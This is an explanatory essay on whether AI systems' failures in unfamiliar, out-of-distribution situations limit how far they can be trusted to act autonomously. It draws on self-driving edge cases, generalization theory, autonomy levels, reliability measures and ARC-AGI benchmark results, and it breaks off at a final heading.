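# Does AI's failure in unfamiliar situations limit how far it can be trusted to act alone?

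## What it means for an AI system to fail in unfamiliar situations

Most AI today uses machine learning, in which a program adjusts itself to fit a large set of examples and is then used on cases outside that set. Such systems tend to do well on cases that resemble the examples and worse, sometimes much worse, on cases that do not. This weakness matters more now that companies sell AI agents, programs that edit files, send messages or spend money instead of only producing text for someone to read. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science on which more than 100 experts advised, lists failure on unfamiliar or unusual inputs among the documented faults of general-purpose AI. It adds that an agent's failures can do more harm because people have fewer chances to step in. Some researchers conclude that people should limit how much high-stakes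 or novel work they give to an AI system acting alone.

The training distribution is the mix of situations in the examples a system learns from, including how often each one appears. Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions in which a system was trained or tested and those in which it is used. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Phil Koopman, an engineer who has worked on self-driving car safety for about 30 years, gives the example of a company that collects its driving data only on sunny days. Even in a car with no faults, rain changes what the cameras record and how the car responds to its controls, so Koopman expects a car trained only on sunny days to struggle in the wet.

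The change can also be hard for a layperson to notice. Plaut's *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* cites a 2018 experiment with neural networks that had learned to detect pneumonia from one hospital's X-rays. They did worse on X-rays from other hospitals than on new ones from the original hospital.

### Four kinds of unfamiliar case

Koopman pictures training data as points on a plane, with one cluster for dry days and another for wet days. A frozen or flooded road lies far outside both clusters. If the data include nothing like it, the car has no basis for a response until it is trained on new data about ice or floods.

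A road that is still damp after rain falls between the clusters of dry and wet roads. The system may treat it, more or less arbitrarily, as fully dry or fully wet, when the right response is something in between. People find this sort of error harder to anticipate because dry and wet roads seem to cover damp ones already.

Other cases fall within the conditions that the data should represent, and are missing only because they are rare. For instance, dry pavement is occasionally slippery where someone has spilled oil or sand. Koopman compares this to learning a lottery's payouts from a million tickets, which will probably not include a grand prize, the outcome that matters most to players. Severe crashes are similarly very rare per mile, but they are what safety engineers worry about most.

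In the fourth kind of unfamiliar situation, only the combination of elements is new. Any good set of driving data includes pedestrians, poles and stop signs, but two scenes that combine them can look almost alike and still require different responses, depending on whether the pole is fixed in the ground. When a pedestrian rests a hand on the fixed pole of a stop sign, the car should stop, let the person cross and then go. When a construction worker holds a stop sign on a loose pole, the car should stop and wait until the worker turns the sign to "slow".

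Researchers call unfamiliar cases out-of-distribution, or OOD, but they define the term differently. A statistician could object that the lottery's grand prize is part of the distribution and merely absent from the sample. *Mixture Data for Training Cannot Ensure Out-of-distribution Generalization* (2023) reserves the term for data outside the convex hull of the training sources, which is roughly everything that blending them can produce. By that definition, a damp road might not count if it really is a blend of dry and wet. Koopman, who says he is aiming for intuition rather than mathematical rigour, would count it. The broad sense is more useful for deciding what a system may do alone. It treats a case as OOD if it is unlike the training examples, or so rare that training included few or none of its kind.

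In driving, an unfamiliar situation is commonly called an "edge case". Koopman defines edge cases as situations under-represented in the training data, so they can look ordinary to a person, although the term misleads people into thinking of something bizarre. His team found that an early perception system had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because its training data included neither rain nor construction zones.

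He also writes that, unless the equipment is defective, any mistake by a driverless car means by definition that it met an edge case. That definition is too broad for this report because it makes "AI fails in unfamiliar situations" true whatever happens, so nobody can infer anything from the claim. Plaut is more careful, excluding faults that were already present in training, including those that testers missed because they were rare, and harms that arise when several systems interact although each behaves safely by itself. Bengio and colleagues likewise distinguish OOD failure from invented facts and arithmetic errors. AI systems also make many mistakes in familiar situations, and those mistakes call for different remedies.

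### Degrees of generalization

Generalization is the ability to handle situations that differ from those encountered before. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) divides it into degrees, the lowest of which is no generalization at all. Examples are a program that plays noughts and crosses by working through every possible position and a sorting routine that has been mathematically proven correct, since neither ever encounters an unfamiliar situation.

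Local generalization, which Chollet also calls robustness, is the ability to handle new examples from a known distribution after training on examples that cover it densely. An image classifier shows this ability if it learns from many labelled photographs of cats and dogs and can then sort photographs it has not seen. Chollet uses the phrase "known unknowns" for this situation, in which the designers know what kind of photograph to expect but not which one will come next.

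Broad generalization, or flexibility, is the ability to handle a whole field of activity, including situations the system's creators could not have foreseen. A car that could drive itself anywhere would have it, as would a household robot that could enter a random kitchen and make a cup of coffee. Chollet places extreme generalization above this level and defines it as the ability to take on entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with anything met before. He named humans, and possibly other intelligent species, as the only examples, and thought that arguably no AI system had yet reached even the broad level. That judgment dates from 2019, before the present language models and agents, and is now out of date, but the scale is still useful. Koopman's four cases all fall outside local generalization as Chollet defines it, because they lack the dense coverage it requires.

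Chollet also separates what is new to the system from what is new to its developers. System-centric generalization is the ability to handle situations the system has not encountered. Developer-aware generalization is the ability to handle situations that neither the system nor its developers have encountered. Rain is new to the sunny-day car, but its engineers know about rain and can gather wet-weather data, write a special rule or keep the car in the garage. At naval air stations, Koopman has seen stop signs that hold road traffic while jet fighters cross. An engineer who has never visited such a base would have no reason to prepare the car for that.

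The difference affects how to interpret a good record. A system may have handled situations that were new to it because its developers anticipated them and built in the answers. Chollet complained that the multi-task benchmarks of his day could not rule this out, since developers knew the tasks beforehand and could prepare for them. Such success is real and often all a customer needs, but it is weak evidence of how the system will handle situations its developers did not anticipate.

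### When more data does not help

Developers usually respond to a failure on unfamiliar cases by collecting more data. A failure is structural when more data of the same kind does not remove it. In Plaut's example, a robot learns to make coffee on a work surface that holds only mugs and ingredients, and one day a vase stands in the way. Breaking the vase might be bad, good or neutral, and the robot's training is compatible with all three. More training on the same surface without a vase would not settle which is right.

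*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) describes experiments with practical systems in computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and health records. Models that performed equally well on ordinary test data behaved differently from one another under stress tests. The training data was compatible with several ways of behaving, and which one a model learned could depend on something as incidental as the settings with which training began.

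More training data may not reduce a model's errors in unfamiliar situations. *Mixture Data for Training Cannot Ensure Out-of-distribution Generalization* reports that errors fell with more data when the test data differed slightly from the training data, but did not necessarily fall when the difference was large. The paper disputes the view that scaling laws, which describe how a model's errors fall steadily as its training set grows, also hold for unfamiliar data.

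*Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning* (2025) describes a simpler experiment on a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. The experimenters kept training it on fresh samples from one fixed distribution and measured its error on data from that distribution every 20,000 steps. The error fell and then levelled off. The paper concludes that longer training alone was unlikely to change the network's behaviour outside that distribution, but this is a judgement, since these measurements covered only familiar data. The task, which involved functions with inputs and coefficients between −1 and 1, is also very different from driving or office work.

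A structural failure is not necessarily permanent. Plaut grants that adding vases to the training data would solve the problem with the vase, but he doubts that anyone can cover every scenario in a sufficiently general setting, especially when the world keeps changing after training ends. Koopman raises a similar doubt about the heavy tail, the very many kinds of situation that are each rare but together common enough to matter.

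### Degrees of autonomy

Whether an AI system's response to an unfamiliar case does damage depends partly on who sees it before it takes effect. Autonomy here means acting without a person approving each action first. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) distinguishes five levels by the role left to the user.

| Level | Role of the user | What the system does | What the user can still do |
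|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Helps on request and waits for approval before acting on its own suggestions | Directs the whole job |
| 2 | Collaborator | Plans and works alongside the user | Edits the plan and takes over any part of the work |
| 3 | Consultant | Leads the work and asks for advice and preferences | Pauses the work and requests changes |
| 4 | Approver | Works alone until it meets an obstacle or a consequential action | Approves or refuses, and supplies things such as passwords |
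| 5 | Observer | Plans, acts and gets round obstacles without any input | Reads the activity logs and can switch the system off |

At level 5, somebody could still be watching the system, but the off-switch offers little protection if nobody reads the logs. A level 5 system that nobody monitors is at the far end of the range. Level 4 is also less secure than it looks. Feng and colleagues warn that users who have lost interest may approve whatever the system asks them to, and that a system may have trouble telling which of its actions are consequential enough to need approval. Systems are likely to misjudge this in unfamiliar cases.

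Such scales are older than AI agents. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces them to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for remotely operated undersea equipment, and also mentions the levels of driving automation that regulators and car makers use. The same label can mean different things on different scales. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) compares the user-centred levels with a scale on which the "consultant" is the AI rather than the user, and the AI speaks only when a person calls on it.

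Feng and colleagues argue that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. An agent that must consult its user before every step has little autonomy, however capable it is, and even a program that only does arithmetic has a lot if it runs all day unsupervised. So a limit on autonomy concerns what people should let AI systems do unchecked, and need not limit what the systems are able to do.

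### Reliability and trustworthiness

*AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), guidance from the US standards agency NIST, defines reliability as the ability to perform as required, without failure, for a given time and "under given conditions". Engineers often write down the conditions in which a system is meant to work, called its operational design domain. A failure rate measured under those conditions may not hold outside them.

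Trustworthiness depends on evidence as well as performance. ISO/IEC's *Trustworthiness* (2022), a vocabulary from the international standards bodies, defines it as the ability to meet stakeholders' expectations "in a verifiable way". NIST requires reliability for trustworthiness, along with other properties such as security, privacy and fairness. For a system that is to act alone, the central issue is the narrower one of whether people have good grounds to rely on it before it acts.

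Two systems can have the same success rate but differ greatly in how predictable their failures are. Suppose each gets 90% of attempts right across 100 tasks. System A always completes the same 90 tasks and always fails the other ten, while System B has a one-in-ten chance of failing each task every time it tries. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measures consistency by running each task repeatedly, taking its success rate *p*, and averaging (2*p* − 1)² over all tasks. System A scores 1, because *p* is 1 or 0 for every task. With enough runs, System B scores about 0.8², or 0.64. People who work with System A can learn which ten tasks to keep for themselves, but those who work with System B have to check everything.

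Rabanser and colleagues define "reliability" more broadly than NIST does, to include consistency, tolerance of disturbances and whether a system's stated confidence matches its results. But they reach the same practical conclusion: an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant and still be unacceptable as an autonomous system. Unfamiliar tasks make the problem harder, because even System A's tidy record covers only those 100 tasks, and a user needs some other reason to rely on it for the 101st.

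AI systems tend to do worse on cases unlike those they learned from, and such cases keep coming up in open settings. Does this mean there is a level of stakes or novelty above which people should not trust an AI system to act alone?

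## The case for a ceiling: unfamiliar situations never run out

Most arguments for a limit on what AI should do alone rest on four premises, though few authors state them all:

1. Failure on unfamiliar cases is structural, so more training of the same kind does not remove it.
2. Work in the open world keeps producing unfamiliar cases.
3. Some of the failures are costly, and nobody catches them in time.
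4. People should trust a system to act alone only if its rate of such failures is below some threshold.

Proponents of a ceiling conclude that people should not let an AI system work alone above a certain level of stakes or novelty.

A simple formula shows how the premises fit together. It is this reference's own, and none of the authors discussed below uses it:

expected harm per task = rate of novel cases × chance of missing them × chance of failing on them × loss

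"Missing" a case means that neither the system nor anyone supervising it detects in time that the case is unfamiliar. Suppose an AI agent pays invoices, and one in 1,000 is unfamiliar. The agent and its supervisors miss half of these, and the agent mishandles 40% of the missed ones, losing $10,000 on each. The expected harm is 0.001 × 0.5 × 0.4 × $10,000, or $2 per invoice. This calculation leaves out mistakes on familiar invoices. It also assumes that an unfamiliar case does no harm once it is detected, which is optimistic for a self-driving car that responds to an unfamiliar situation by stopping in a fast lane.

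Each of the four main replies to the argument denies a different premise.

| Premise | Part of the formula | Reply that denies it |
|---|---|---|
| Failure on unfamiliar cases is structural | Chance of failing | Failure rates keep falling |
| Open-world work keeps producing unfamiliar cases | Rate of novel cases | Operators can confine AI to familiar conditions |
| Nobody catches the costly failures in time | Chance of missing | A system that notices unfamiliar cases can stop or ask |
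| Trust requires a failure rate below some threshold | How much expected harm is tolerable | People fail under novelty too |

The last reply is an argument only against holding AI to a stricter threshold than people apply to each other.

### How rare cases can defeat testing

In *Software Risk and Autonomy*, a talk at a NASA workshop, Koopman (2018) imagines a developer who has tested a driverless car for a billion miles, which he estimates is about 25 round trips on every road in the world. He supposes that the car meets an unsafe "surprise", a dangerous situation its designers did not think of, once every million miles. The test would then turn up about 1,000 surprises.

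If there are 100 equally common kinds of surprise, each kind comes up once every 100 million miles, or about ten times in the test, and with luck the engineers fix them all.

If there are 100,000 equally common kinds of surprise, each comes up only once every 100 billion miles. Nearly all of the 1,000 surprises in the test are then of different kinds, and they cover about 1% of all kinds. Even if the engineers fix every one, the car still meets an unsafe surprise every 1.01 million miles, instead of every million. Halving the original rate would take about 69 billion miles of testing and fixing.

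Koopman calls this the heavy tail ceiling. It limits how safe cars can become when developers drive them, wait for failures and fix each one. In *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing*, a 2018 Safe Autonomy post about his paper on the subject, he wrote that a heavy tail could make it impossible to reach acceptable safety this way. Cars would also have to recognize and cope with situations nobody foresaw. Simulators and closed test tracks do not remove the problem, because they cover only what somebody has thought of. Collecting the same amount of data again does not remove it either, since, according to Safe Autonomy, the rare cases in a second billion miles may differ substantially from those in the first.

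Before any repairs, a chart of surprises per mile would look the same whether there were 100 kinds of surprise or 100,000. The Good-Turing estimate distinguishes the two cases. It divides the number of kinds seen exactly once by the total number of surprises seen, which gives roughly the chance that the next surprise will be of a new kind. If there are 100 kinds, almost none will have appeared exactly once after 1,000 surprises, so the estimate is near 0. If there are 100,000, about 990 kinds will have appeared exactly once, so the estimate is about 99%.

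A developer could make this estimate from its own records, but the result depends on how finely the engineers sort surprises into kinds. A person in a yellow coat in the rain and a person in a yellow coat beside roadworks might count as one kind or two. It is probably most useful to count two surprises as the same kind if one repair would fix both. The estimate also assumes that future driving will resemble the test, so it does not cover a move to a new city.

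Koopman's arithmetic assumes that each repair removes only one kind of surprise. A repair that taught the car something general might remove thousands of kinds at once. But Koopman also warns, in his later essay on edge cases, that retraining a car on a known problem sometimes fails to fix it. He suspects the cause is end-to-end learning, in which a car's software learns the whole job of driving from data, because engineers then struggle to work out which new data will change an unwanted behavior.

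The example also doesn't show how many kinds of surprise real roads contain, because the 100,000 kinds are an illustration rather than a measurement. Koopman put a question mark after "Heavy Tail Distribution" on his slide. Much of the evidence for a heavy tail consists of examples. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, in *Edge Cases For Self Driving Cars* (2017), collected his from the narrow one-way streets around his home in Cambridge, Massachusetts, where nobody can pass a stopped vehicle. A driver stuck behind one has to judge whether to sound the horn. Brooks recommends a gentle toot for someone who is texting, a loud one for a plumber's van, and none when someone is helping a frail passenger out of a car. One morning roadworks blocked the only legal way out of his street, so he drove the wrong way down a one-way street.

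None of these situations is bizarre, and Brooks expected similar ones in thousands, perhaps millions, of other neighbourhoods. He suspected that people would end up wanting cars as intelligent as humans to handle them all. But his examples are better evidence that driving is complicated than that it is dangerous. A car that cannot determine whether to sound its horn will be slow and annoying, but the loss in the formula is small.

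Brooks also predicted a delay rather than a permanent limit. He wrote that driverless cars would arrive within many readers' lifetimes, though perhaps not in his own neighbourhood for thirty years. In an interview excerpted in FlowingData's *iRobot founder with a practical view of AI and robotics* (2025), he still thought people underestimated "the long tail of the natural environment". He said a truck was driving itself on the Autobahn at 100 kilometres an hour by 1990, and that the long tail was why the rest had taken so long.

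### Why more examples might not be enough

A heavy tail would matter less if a system could work out how to handle a new case from what it already knew. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, argues that neural networks have no good way to do this. *This one important fact about current AI explains almost everything* takes its title from his claim that current machine learning is "lousy at outliers", by which he means unusual circumstances. He traces the idea to experiments he wrote about in 1998 with small, three-layer networks, which could generalize a little beyond their training examples but made systematic errors further away.

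Marcus explains the difference with the English past tense. People can learn "sang" and "thought" as individual cases or by their similarity to other verbs, but the rule "add -ed" applies to any regular verb, however unfamiliar. Readers understand his colleague Steven Pinker's example, "Yeltsin outgorbacheved Gorbachev", although they have never seen the verb before. Similarly, a driver who knows not to run into big things can avoid an overturned double trailer without having seen one before. Marcus thinks that neural networks are poor at learning rules this abstract, and that symbolic systems, which follow explicit rules as a calculator does, are good at applying them. He favours combining the two, so the ceiling he describes applies to current methods and not to machines in general.

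He claims that these techniques fail when a case is "far enough" from the training examples. That is hard to test without an independent measure of distance, because anyone can explain away a success by saying the case was not far enough. Collections of absurd errors show that failures happen, but not how often.

In *Face It, Self-Driving Cars Still Haven’t Earned Their Stripes*, Marcus argues that driverless cars still struggled with edge cases, such as the wet concrete in which one had just got stuck in San Francisco, though he concedes that snow and rain had become less of a problem since he complained about them in 2016. He also claims that more complicated fields contain more unanticipated outliers, and expects the same trouble in medicine and with household robots. The progress on snow and rain supports the view that engineers can fix particular weaknesses, and the San Francisco incident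 supports his view that there are always more, but neither shows whether the total number of weaknesses is rising or falling.

Mary Cummings, an engineer who studies how people and automated systems share work, places the limit at a particular kind of reasoning. *Man versus Machine or Man + Machine?* (Cummings, 2014) adds expertise to the three levels of behaviour that Jens Rasmussen described in 1983, which are skill, rule and knowledge. Cummings argues that uncertainty increases with each level. The driving examples below come from her later work, and the last column gives her 2014 assessment.

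| Level | What it involves | Driving example | Scope for automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill | Practised, almost automatic movements | Staying in lane | The best candidate, if the sensors are reliable |
| Rule | Choosing and following a stored procedure | Stopping at a stop sign | Possible, if the rules are well established and tested |
| Knowledge | Using a mental model to plan towards a goal | Recognizing a stop sign half hidden by leaves | Automation can help to organize and filter information |
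| Expertise | Using judgement when much is unknown | Making sense of several conflicting signs | Human reasoning is better, but automation can assist |

Cummings (2021), in *Rethinking the Maturity of Artificial Intelligence in Safety-Critical Settings*, explains the gap between the lower and upper levels. Bottom-up reasoning builds a picture of the world from what the senses take in. Top-down reasoning uses experience and expectation to fill in what is missing, as when a driver sees lane markings partly covered by snow and infers where the rest must be. She argues that machine learning does only the bottom-up part. More data on snow-covered markings or signs obscured by leaves would help with those cases, but she doubts that anyone could keep adding data for new cases indefinitely.

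One of her examples is a 2017 collision in Las Vegas. A tractor-trailer backed slowly towards a driverless shuttle, and the truck's driver expected the shuttle to back up too, as a human driver would have. The shuttle had no rule for the situation. It is an imperfect example of failed reasoning, because the shuttle could not have reversed even if it had understood what was happening.

Cummings concludes that AI should not operate in safety-critical systems without significant human oversight. She disagrees with Marcus about the remedy, arguing that combining neural networks with symbolic rules would not give a machine top-down reasoning or judgement. But she warns that demanding perfection could deprive people of the technology's benefits, and she sees a use for imperfect driverless shuttles that run at low speed in protected places. How far she would trust AI to act alone therefore depends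 on where it operates as well as on what it can do.

Rasmussen's levels are still useful for asking what a job requires, but the column on automation is dated. When Cummings wrote it, she could still describe machine learning that recognizes objects without labelled examples as "quite immature". The levels also don't measure novelty. A law exam question may require expertise from a person but closely resemble thousands of questions in a language model's training data, while a half-hidden sign that is easy for a person may be unfamiliar to the machine. So a system could do well on some expert work and still fail at an apparently simpler task. Cummings (2025) still raises the concern in *Systems Engineering & Safety-Critical AI*, which lists "AI blind spots" as something that affects design and testing.

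### The argument that no machine can succeed

Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith go further than the other critics and claim that machines will never match general human intelligence. In *There is no Artificial General Intelligence* (2019), they argued that nobody can build a mathematical model of how people behave in conversation. Because computer programs can only carry out mathematical models, they concluded that no program could converse as people do, an ability they thought general intelligence requires. They still thought more limited dialogue systems could be useful.

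In *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026), Landgrebe and Smith apply similar reasoning to open environments in general. They distinguish logic systems, whose behaviour explicit equations can capture, from complex systems, which keep evolving, depend on their context and have no stable set of possible states. They count people and their surroundings as complex systems, which they say mathematics can model only partially. Their earlier article, *Why machines do not understand* (2023), compares such a partial model to a weather forecast.

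The technical part of the argument concerns ergodicity. Roughly, a process is ergodic if following one case for long enough gives the same average as looking at many cases at once. Landgrebe and Smith borrow an example of a non-ergodic process from the physicist Ole Peters. In each round of a bet, a gambler's money is multiplied by either 1.5 or 0.6, with equal probability. The average across many gamblers rises by 5% a round, because (1.5 + 0.6) / 2 = 1.05. But a typical gambler wins only about half the rounds, which multiplies their money by about √(1.5 × 0.6), or 0.949, per round, so nearly everyone eventually goes broke.

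They connect this to machine learning through the quantity that training minimizes, which is the average error on *n* examples:

R̂(*f*) = (1/*n*) Σ ℓ(*f*(*x*ᵢ), *y*ᵢ)

Here *f* is the system, *x*ᵢ is an input, *y*ᵢ is the right answer and ℓ measures how wrong the system's answer is. A low average is good evidence of low error in use only if the examples and the cases in use come from the same distribution. Landgrebe and Smith argue that human intelligence and its environment are non-ergodic, so the two distributions always differ and good test results don't guarantee low error in use.

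Landgrebe and Smith answer two theoretical objections. The first is based on a theorem that a large enough neural network can approximate any continuous function over a bounded range of inputs. They reply that the theorem does not show that training will find the right network, and that it assumes a fixed function, which an ever-changing world may not provide. The second objection is that brains are physical, so a powerful enough computer could simulate one. As materialists, they accept that brains are physical, but they point out that a simulation would need the right equations and the starting state of roughly 10²⁶ particles, which nobody can obtain.

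Those are reasonable answers to anyone who thinks mathematics or physics guarantees success, but they do not show that machines must fail, let alone fail often. A system can perform well without a guarantee. People plan flights and harvests around weather forecasts, even though no forecast fully models the weather.

The step from non-ergodicity to a changed distribution is also weak. The odds in Peters's bet are the same in every round, so a program that learned them from past rounds would be just as accurate about future ones. Landgrebe and Smith rightly warn that real complex systems are less regular than this bet, but the argument then needs evidence of how much the conditions of a particular job change, which non-ergodicity alone does not provide.

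Landgrebe and Smith also predict that machines will not be able to handle sequences of text that are absent from their training material. Taken literally, this is false, since language models regularly respond sensibly to long passages that nobody has written before. Landgrebe and Smith accept that models show measurable but more modest performance on tests designed to keep the answers out of the training data. They also describe language models as very effective for writing software when people carefully review the output.

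### From some failures to too many

Even if unfamiliar cases never run out, failures on them could become rare enough to accept. Suppose a car meets one unsafe surprise per million miles, and there are infinitely many kinds of surprise. Half of all surprises are of the most common kind, a quarter are of the next, an eighth are of the one after that, and so on forever. Fixing only the ten most common kinds would cut the rate to about one surprise per billion miles, although infinitely many kinds would remain. So the number of unfixed kinds matters less than how much of the danger they account for.

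A commenter named Brad made much the same point under Brooks's essay. He wrote that the number of problem situations would never reach zero, and that the only question was when it would be small enough to put the cars on the road. Brooks replied that he had trouble seeing where they disagreed, since his own point was that this would take a long time. Koopman also accepts that engineers don't need to catch every edge case, only enough of them that people can live with the remaining risk. On whether they can, he says "Perhaps", but he thinks robotaxis are easily a decade away from that point, if they can reach it at all, and will need remote human assistants in the meantime.

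Whether the argument for a ceiling succeeds depends on how many failures are acceptable. The New Lines Institute (2026), a think tank, writes that today's general-purpose models cannot meet the bar for safety-critical use, and calls for guarantees on their performance. It asks developers to minimize the probability of harmful outputs and reduce their severity, which is a more modest aim than eliminating failures. If the standard were no failures at all in an open environment, the argument for a ceiling would succeed, but the same standard would rule out human drivers and doctors.

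For any threshold above zero, the ceiling is the largest acceptable loss, which equals the tolerable harm per task divided by the product of the formula's other three terms. If the firm with the invoice agent will tolerate $2 of expected harm per invoice, it can let the agent act alone where a mistake costs up to $10,000. If the agent improves so that it misses a quarter of unfamiliar invoices instead of half, the ceiling doubles to $20,000. The ceiling is permanent only if the product of those three terms can never fall below some level, which none of these authors has established.

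Average harm can still be a poor guide to what people should allow. In Peters's bet, the average result looks good even though nearly every gambler is ruined. Similarly, a low expected loss per task is little help when a single failure could do irreversible harm, such as killing someone or destroying a company. People may reasonably demand a much lower failure rate for such work, or refuse to hand it over to AI.

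The number of failures also grows with use. At one unsafe surprise per million miles, a fleet would meet about one a year if it drove a million miles annually, and about 1,000 if it drove a billion. Koopman adds that expanding to more cities exposes cars to more edge cases, and that a fleet can't keep relying on luck as it grows.

The case for a ceiling is strongest where a single failure is very harmful, the danger is spread across many rare kinds of situation, and each repair fixes only one of them. For example, suppose a self-driving system faces 100,000 equally common kinds of unsafe surprise, and each kind is fixed after it first appears. Cutting the rate from one unsafe surprise per million miles to one per 100 million would then take about 460 billion miles of driving.

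## The case against a fixed ceiling: failure rates keep falling

AI can still sometimes fail in unfamiliar situations while the harm from those failures keeps shrinking. The invoice agent described earlier mishandles 40% of the unfamiliar invoices that nobody catches. If better models halved that share every year, it would be about 0.04% after ten years. A firm that tolerates $2 of expected harm per invoice could then let the agent act alone where a mistake costs up to about $10 million, instead of $10,000.

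Now suppose that no improvement can bring the failure rate, originally 40%, below 1%. The limit would then stop rising at $400,000. If failure on unfamiliar cases is structural, that shows at most that the failure rate has some minimum, not that the minimum is high enough to matter.

Greg Kamradt, president of the ARC Prize Foundation, which tests AI on unfamiliar puzzles and games, thinks AI now fails much less often in unfamiliar situations. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of a model released in September 2026, he calls the model a "meaningful step change" in solving novel environments and in how efficiently it learns to do so. Before the results came in, Chollet, who co-founded the foundation, said that any rapid rise in scores on its newest test would be real progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), according to Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test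 that will warn when AGI arrives*. The foundation defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can.

### How unfamiliar cases become manageable

Broader training can make many unfamiliar cases familiar at once. If each fix in Koopman's heavy-tail example removed 1,000 related kinds of surprise instead of one, halving the rate of surprises would take about 69 million miles instead of 69 billion.

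Wide use also makes rare cases appear sooner. Bengio and colleagues estimate that at least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week, so a request that one user in 100 million makes in a given week would turn up about seven times. Developers still have to notice the failures and repair them, and Koopman's warning that retraining sometimes fails to fix a known problem applies here too. Learning from use also means that somebody suffers the first failure, which is acceptable when the failure is a badly formatted invoice but not when it is a fatal crash.

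The third way is for a system to work out an answer when it meets the case. The best evidence comes from the foundation's tests, starting with ARC-AGI-1, which Chollet introduced in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to infer the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. Every puzzle is different, so memorized answers don't help.

Language models grew more than 10,000-fold between 2020 and early 2024, yet the best scores on the ARC-AGI-1 puzzle test stayed around 34%, according to *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), the paper on the test's successor. Two techniques then raised scores. Training the model further on the examples in each new puzzle raised the best eligible competition score to 53.5% in 2024. The other technique, used by OpenAI's o1 and o3, was to have the model reason through intermediate steps before answering. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize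 Foundation, 2026), the paper on the third test, reports that models without such techniques still did poorly on ARC-AGI-1 in March 2026.

This history supports the first premise as worded, because more training of the same kind barely helped. But it also counts against a fixed ceiling, because researchers overcame the obstacle once they tried a different approach.

### What the ARC tests measure

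ARC-AGI-2 came out in March 2025, with the same format as ARC-AGI-1 but puzzles that need longer chains of reasoning. People take about 300 seconds on average to solve one, compared with 30 for its predecessor. The ARC Prize Foundation tested the puzzles on more than 400 untrained participants and confirmed that people could solve every one. At launch, Claude 3.7 scored 0.0% and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 1.3%, according to eWeek. OpenAI's o3 scored 3.0% in May 2025, and the company's GPT-5.6 Sol reached a verified 92.5% in July 2026.

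ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with simple games on a 64 × 64 grid. The player isn't told the rules or the goal, and has to work them out by pressing keys or clicking on cells and seeing what changes, then carry out a plan. Later levels combine ideas from earlier ones. The designers left out words, numbers and familiar symbols. They treated two games as too similar if one program could solve both and was at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined. Of the 135 games, 25 are public. The other 110 are hidden and, according to *ARC-AGI-3*, intentionally out-of-distribution relative to the public ones.

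The score rewards learning quickly. For each level that a model completes, the basic formula is

level score = (actions a typical successful human took / actions the model took)²

A model that needs twice as many actions as the human baseline gets 25% for the level, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1%. Unfinished levels score zero, later levels count for more, and a cap limits the credit for beating the human baseline.

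Ten members of the public tried each game, and a game qualified if at least two of them finished it. The foundation's statement that humans can solve 100% of the games therefore doesn't mean that a typical person can. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the gameplay logs that the average tester would have scored 48%. The foundation made the baseline more typical in April 2026. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the original baseline, the second-best player on each level, had rewarded luck.

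At ARC-AGI-3's release, the best model, Anthropic's Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. A model would get about that score if it completed the first of five levels at human efficiency in one game out of 13, and completed nothing else. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes how two later models failed that spring. Sometimes they worked out what a single action did but not the general rule behind it. They also mistook new games for ones they knew from training, an error that critics of machine learning would expect.

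GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% by July. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in one test set-up and 99.9% in another.

### Why Astra has two scores

To play a game, a language model needs a harness, software that sends it each new screen, carries out its moves and controls how much of its earlier work it can still use. In July, OpenAI complained that the official harness deleted GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarized long histories instead, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

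OpenAI had an obvious interest in a higher score, but Chollet accepted the principle. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that he ruled out harnesses built for the benchmark but allowed general-purpose settings that every customer can use. The distinction was justified. When researchers built a special harness using three public games, it raised Opus 4.6 from 0.0% to 97.1% on a variant of another game but left it at 0.0% on a different one, so the 97.1% partly reflected the intelligence of the people who built the harness.

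The foundation now reports two figures, one from each of two harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning and condenses long conversations, using features the model's developer designed. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives scores at six levels of reasoning effort, three of which are below.

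| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The hidden games were equally unfamiliar under both harnesses, so the gap between the columns mostly reflects how much Astra benefits from keeping what it has already worked out, rather than how it responds to novelty. When Astra kept its memory, extra reasoning effort made almost no difference.

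The 62.7% is the right figure to compare with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, as TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out, because both come from the standard set-up. The 99.9% is closer to what a customer would get from a well-built agent, which would normally keep its memory. But the same model lost more than a third of its score when testers changed the software around it, so a good result for one agent may not carry over to another that uses the same model.

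Astra's play suggests that it was learning the games rather than stumbling on solutions. At maximum effort with the Provider Adapter, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. In another test, with a code interpreter, it wrote separate programs to find routes through a guarded maze, handle combat, model the guards' patrols and check its predictions against what happened on the screen. The human testers had no such tools, so this test isn't a fair comparison with people, but it shows a system building a model of an unfamiliar situation and correcting it.

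### When a test becomes a target

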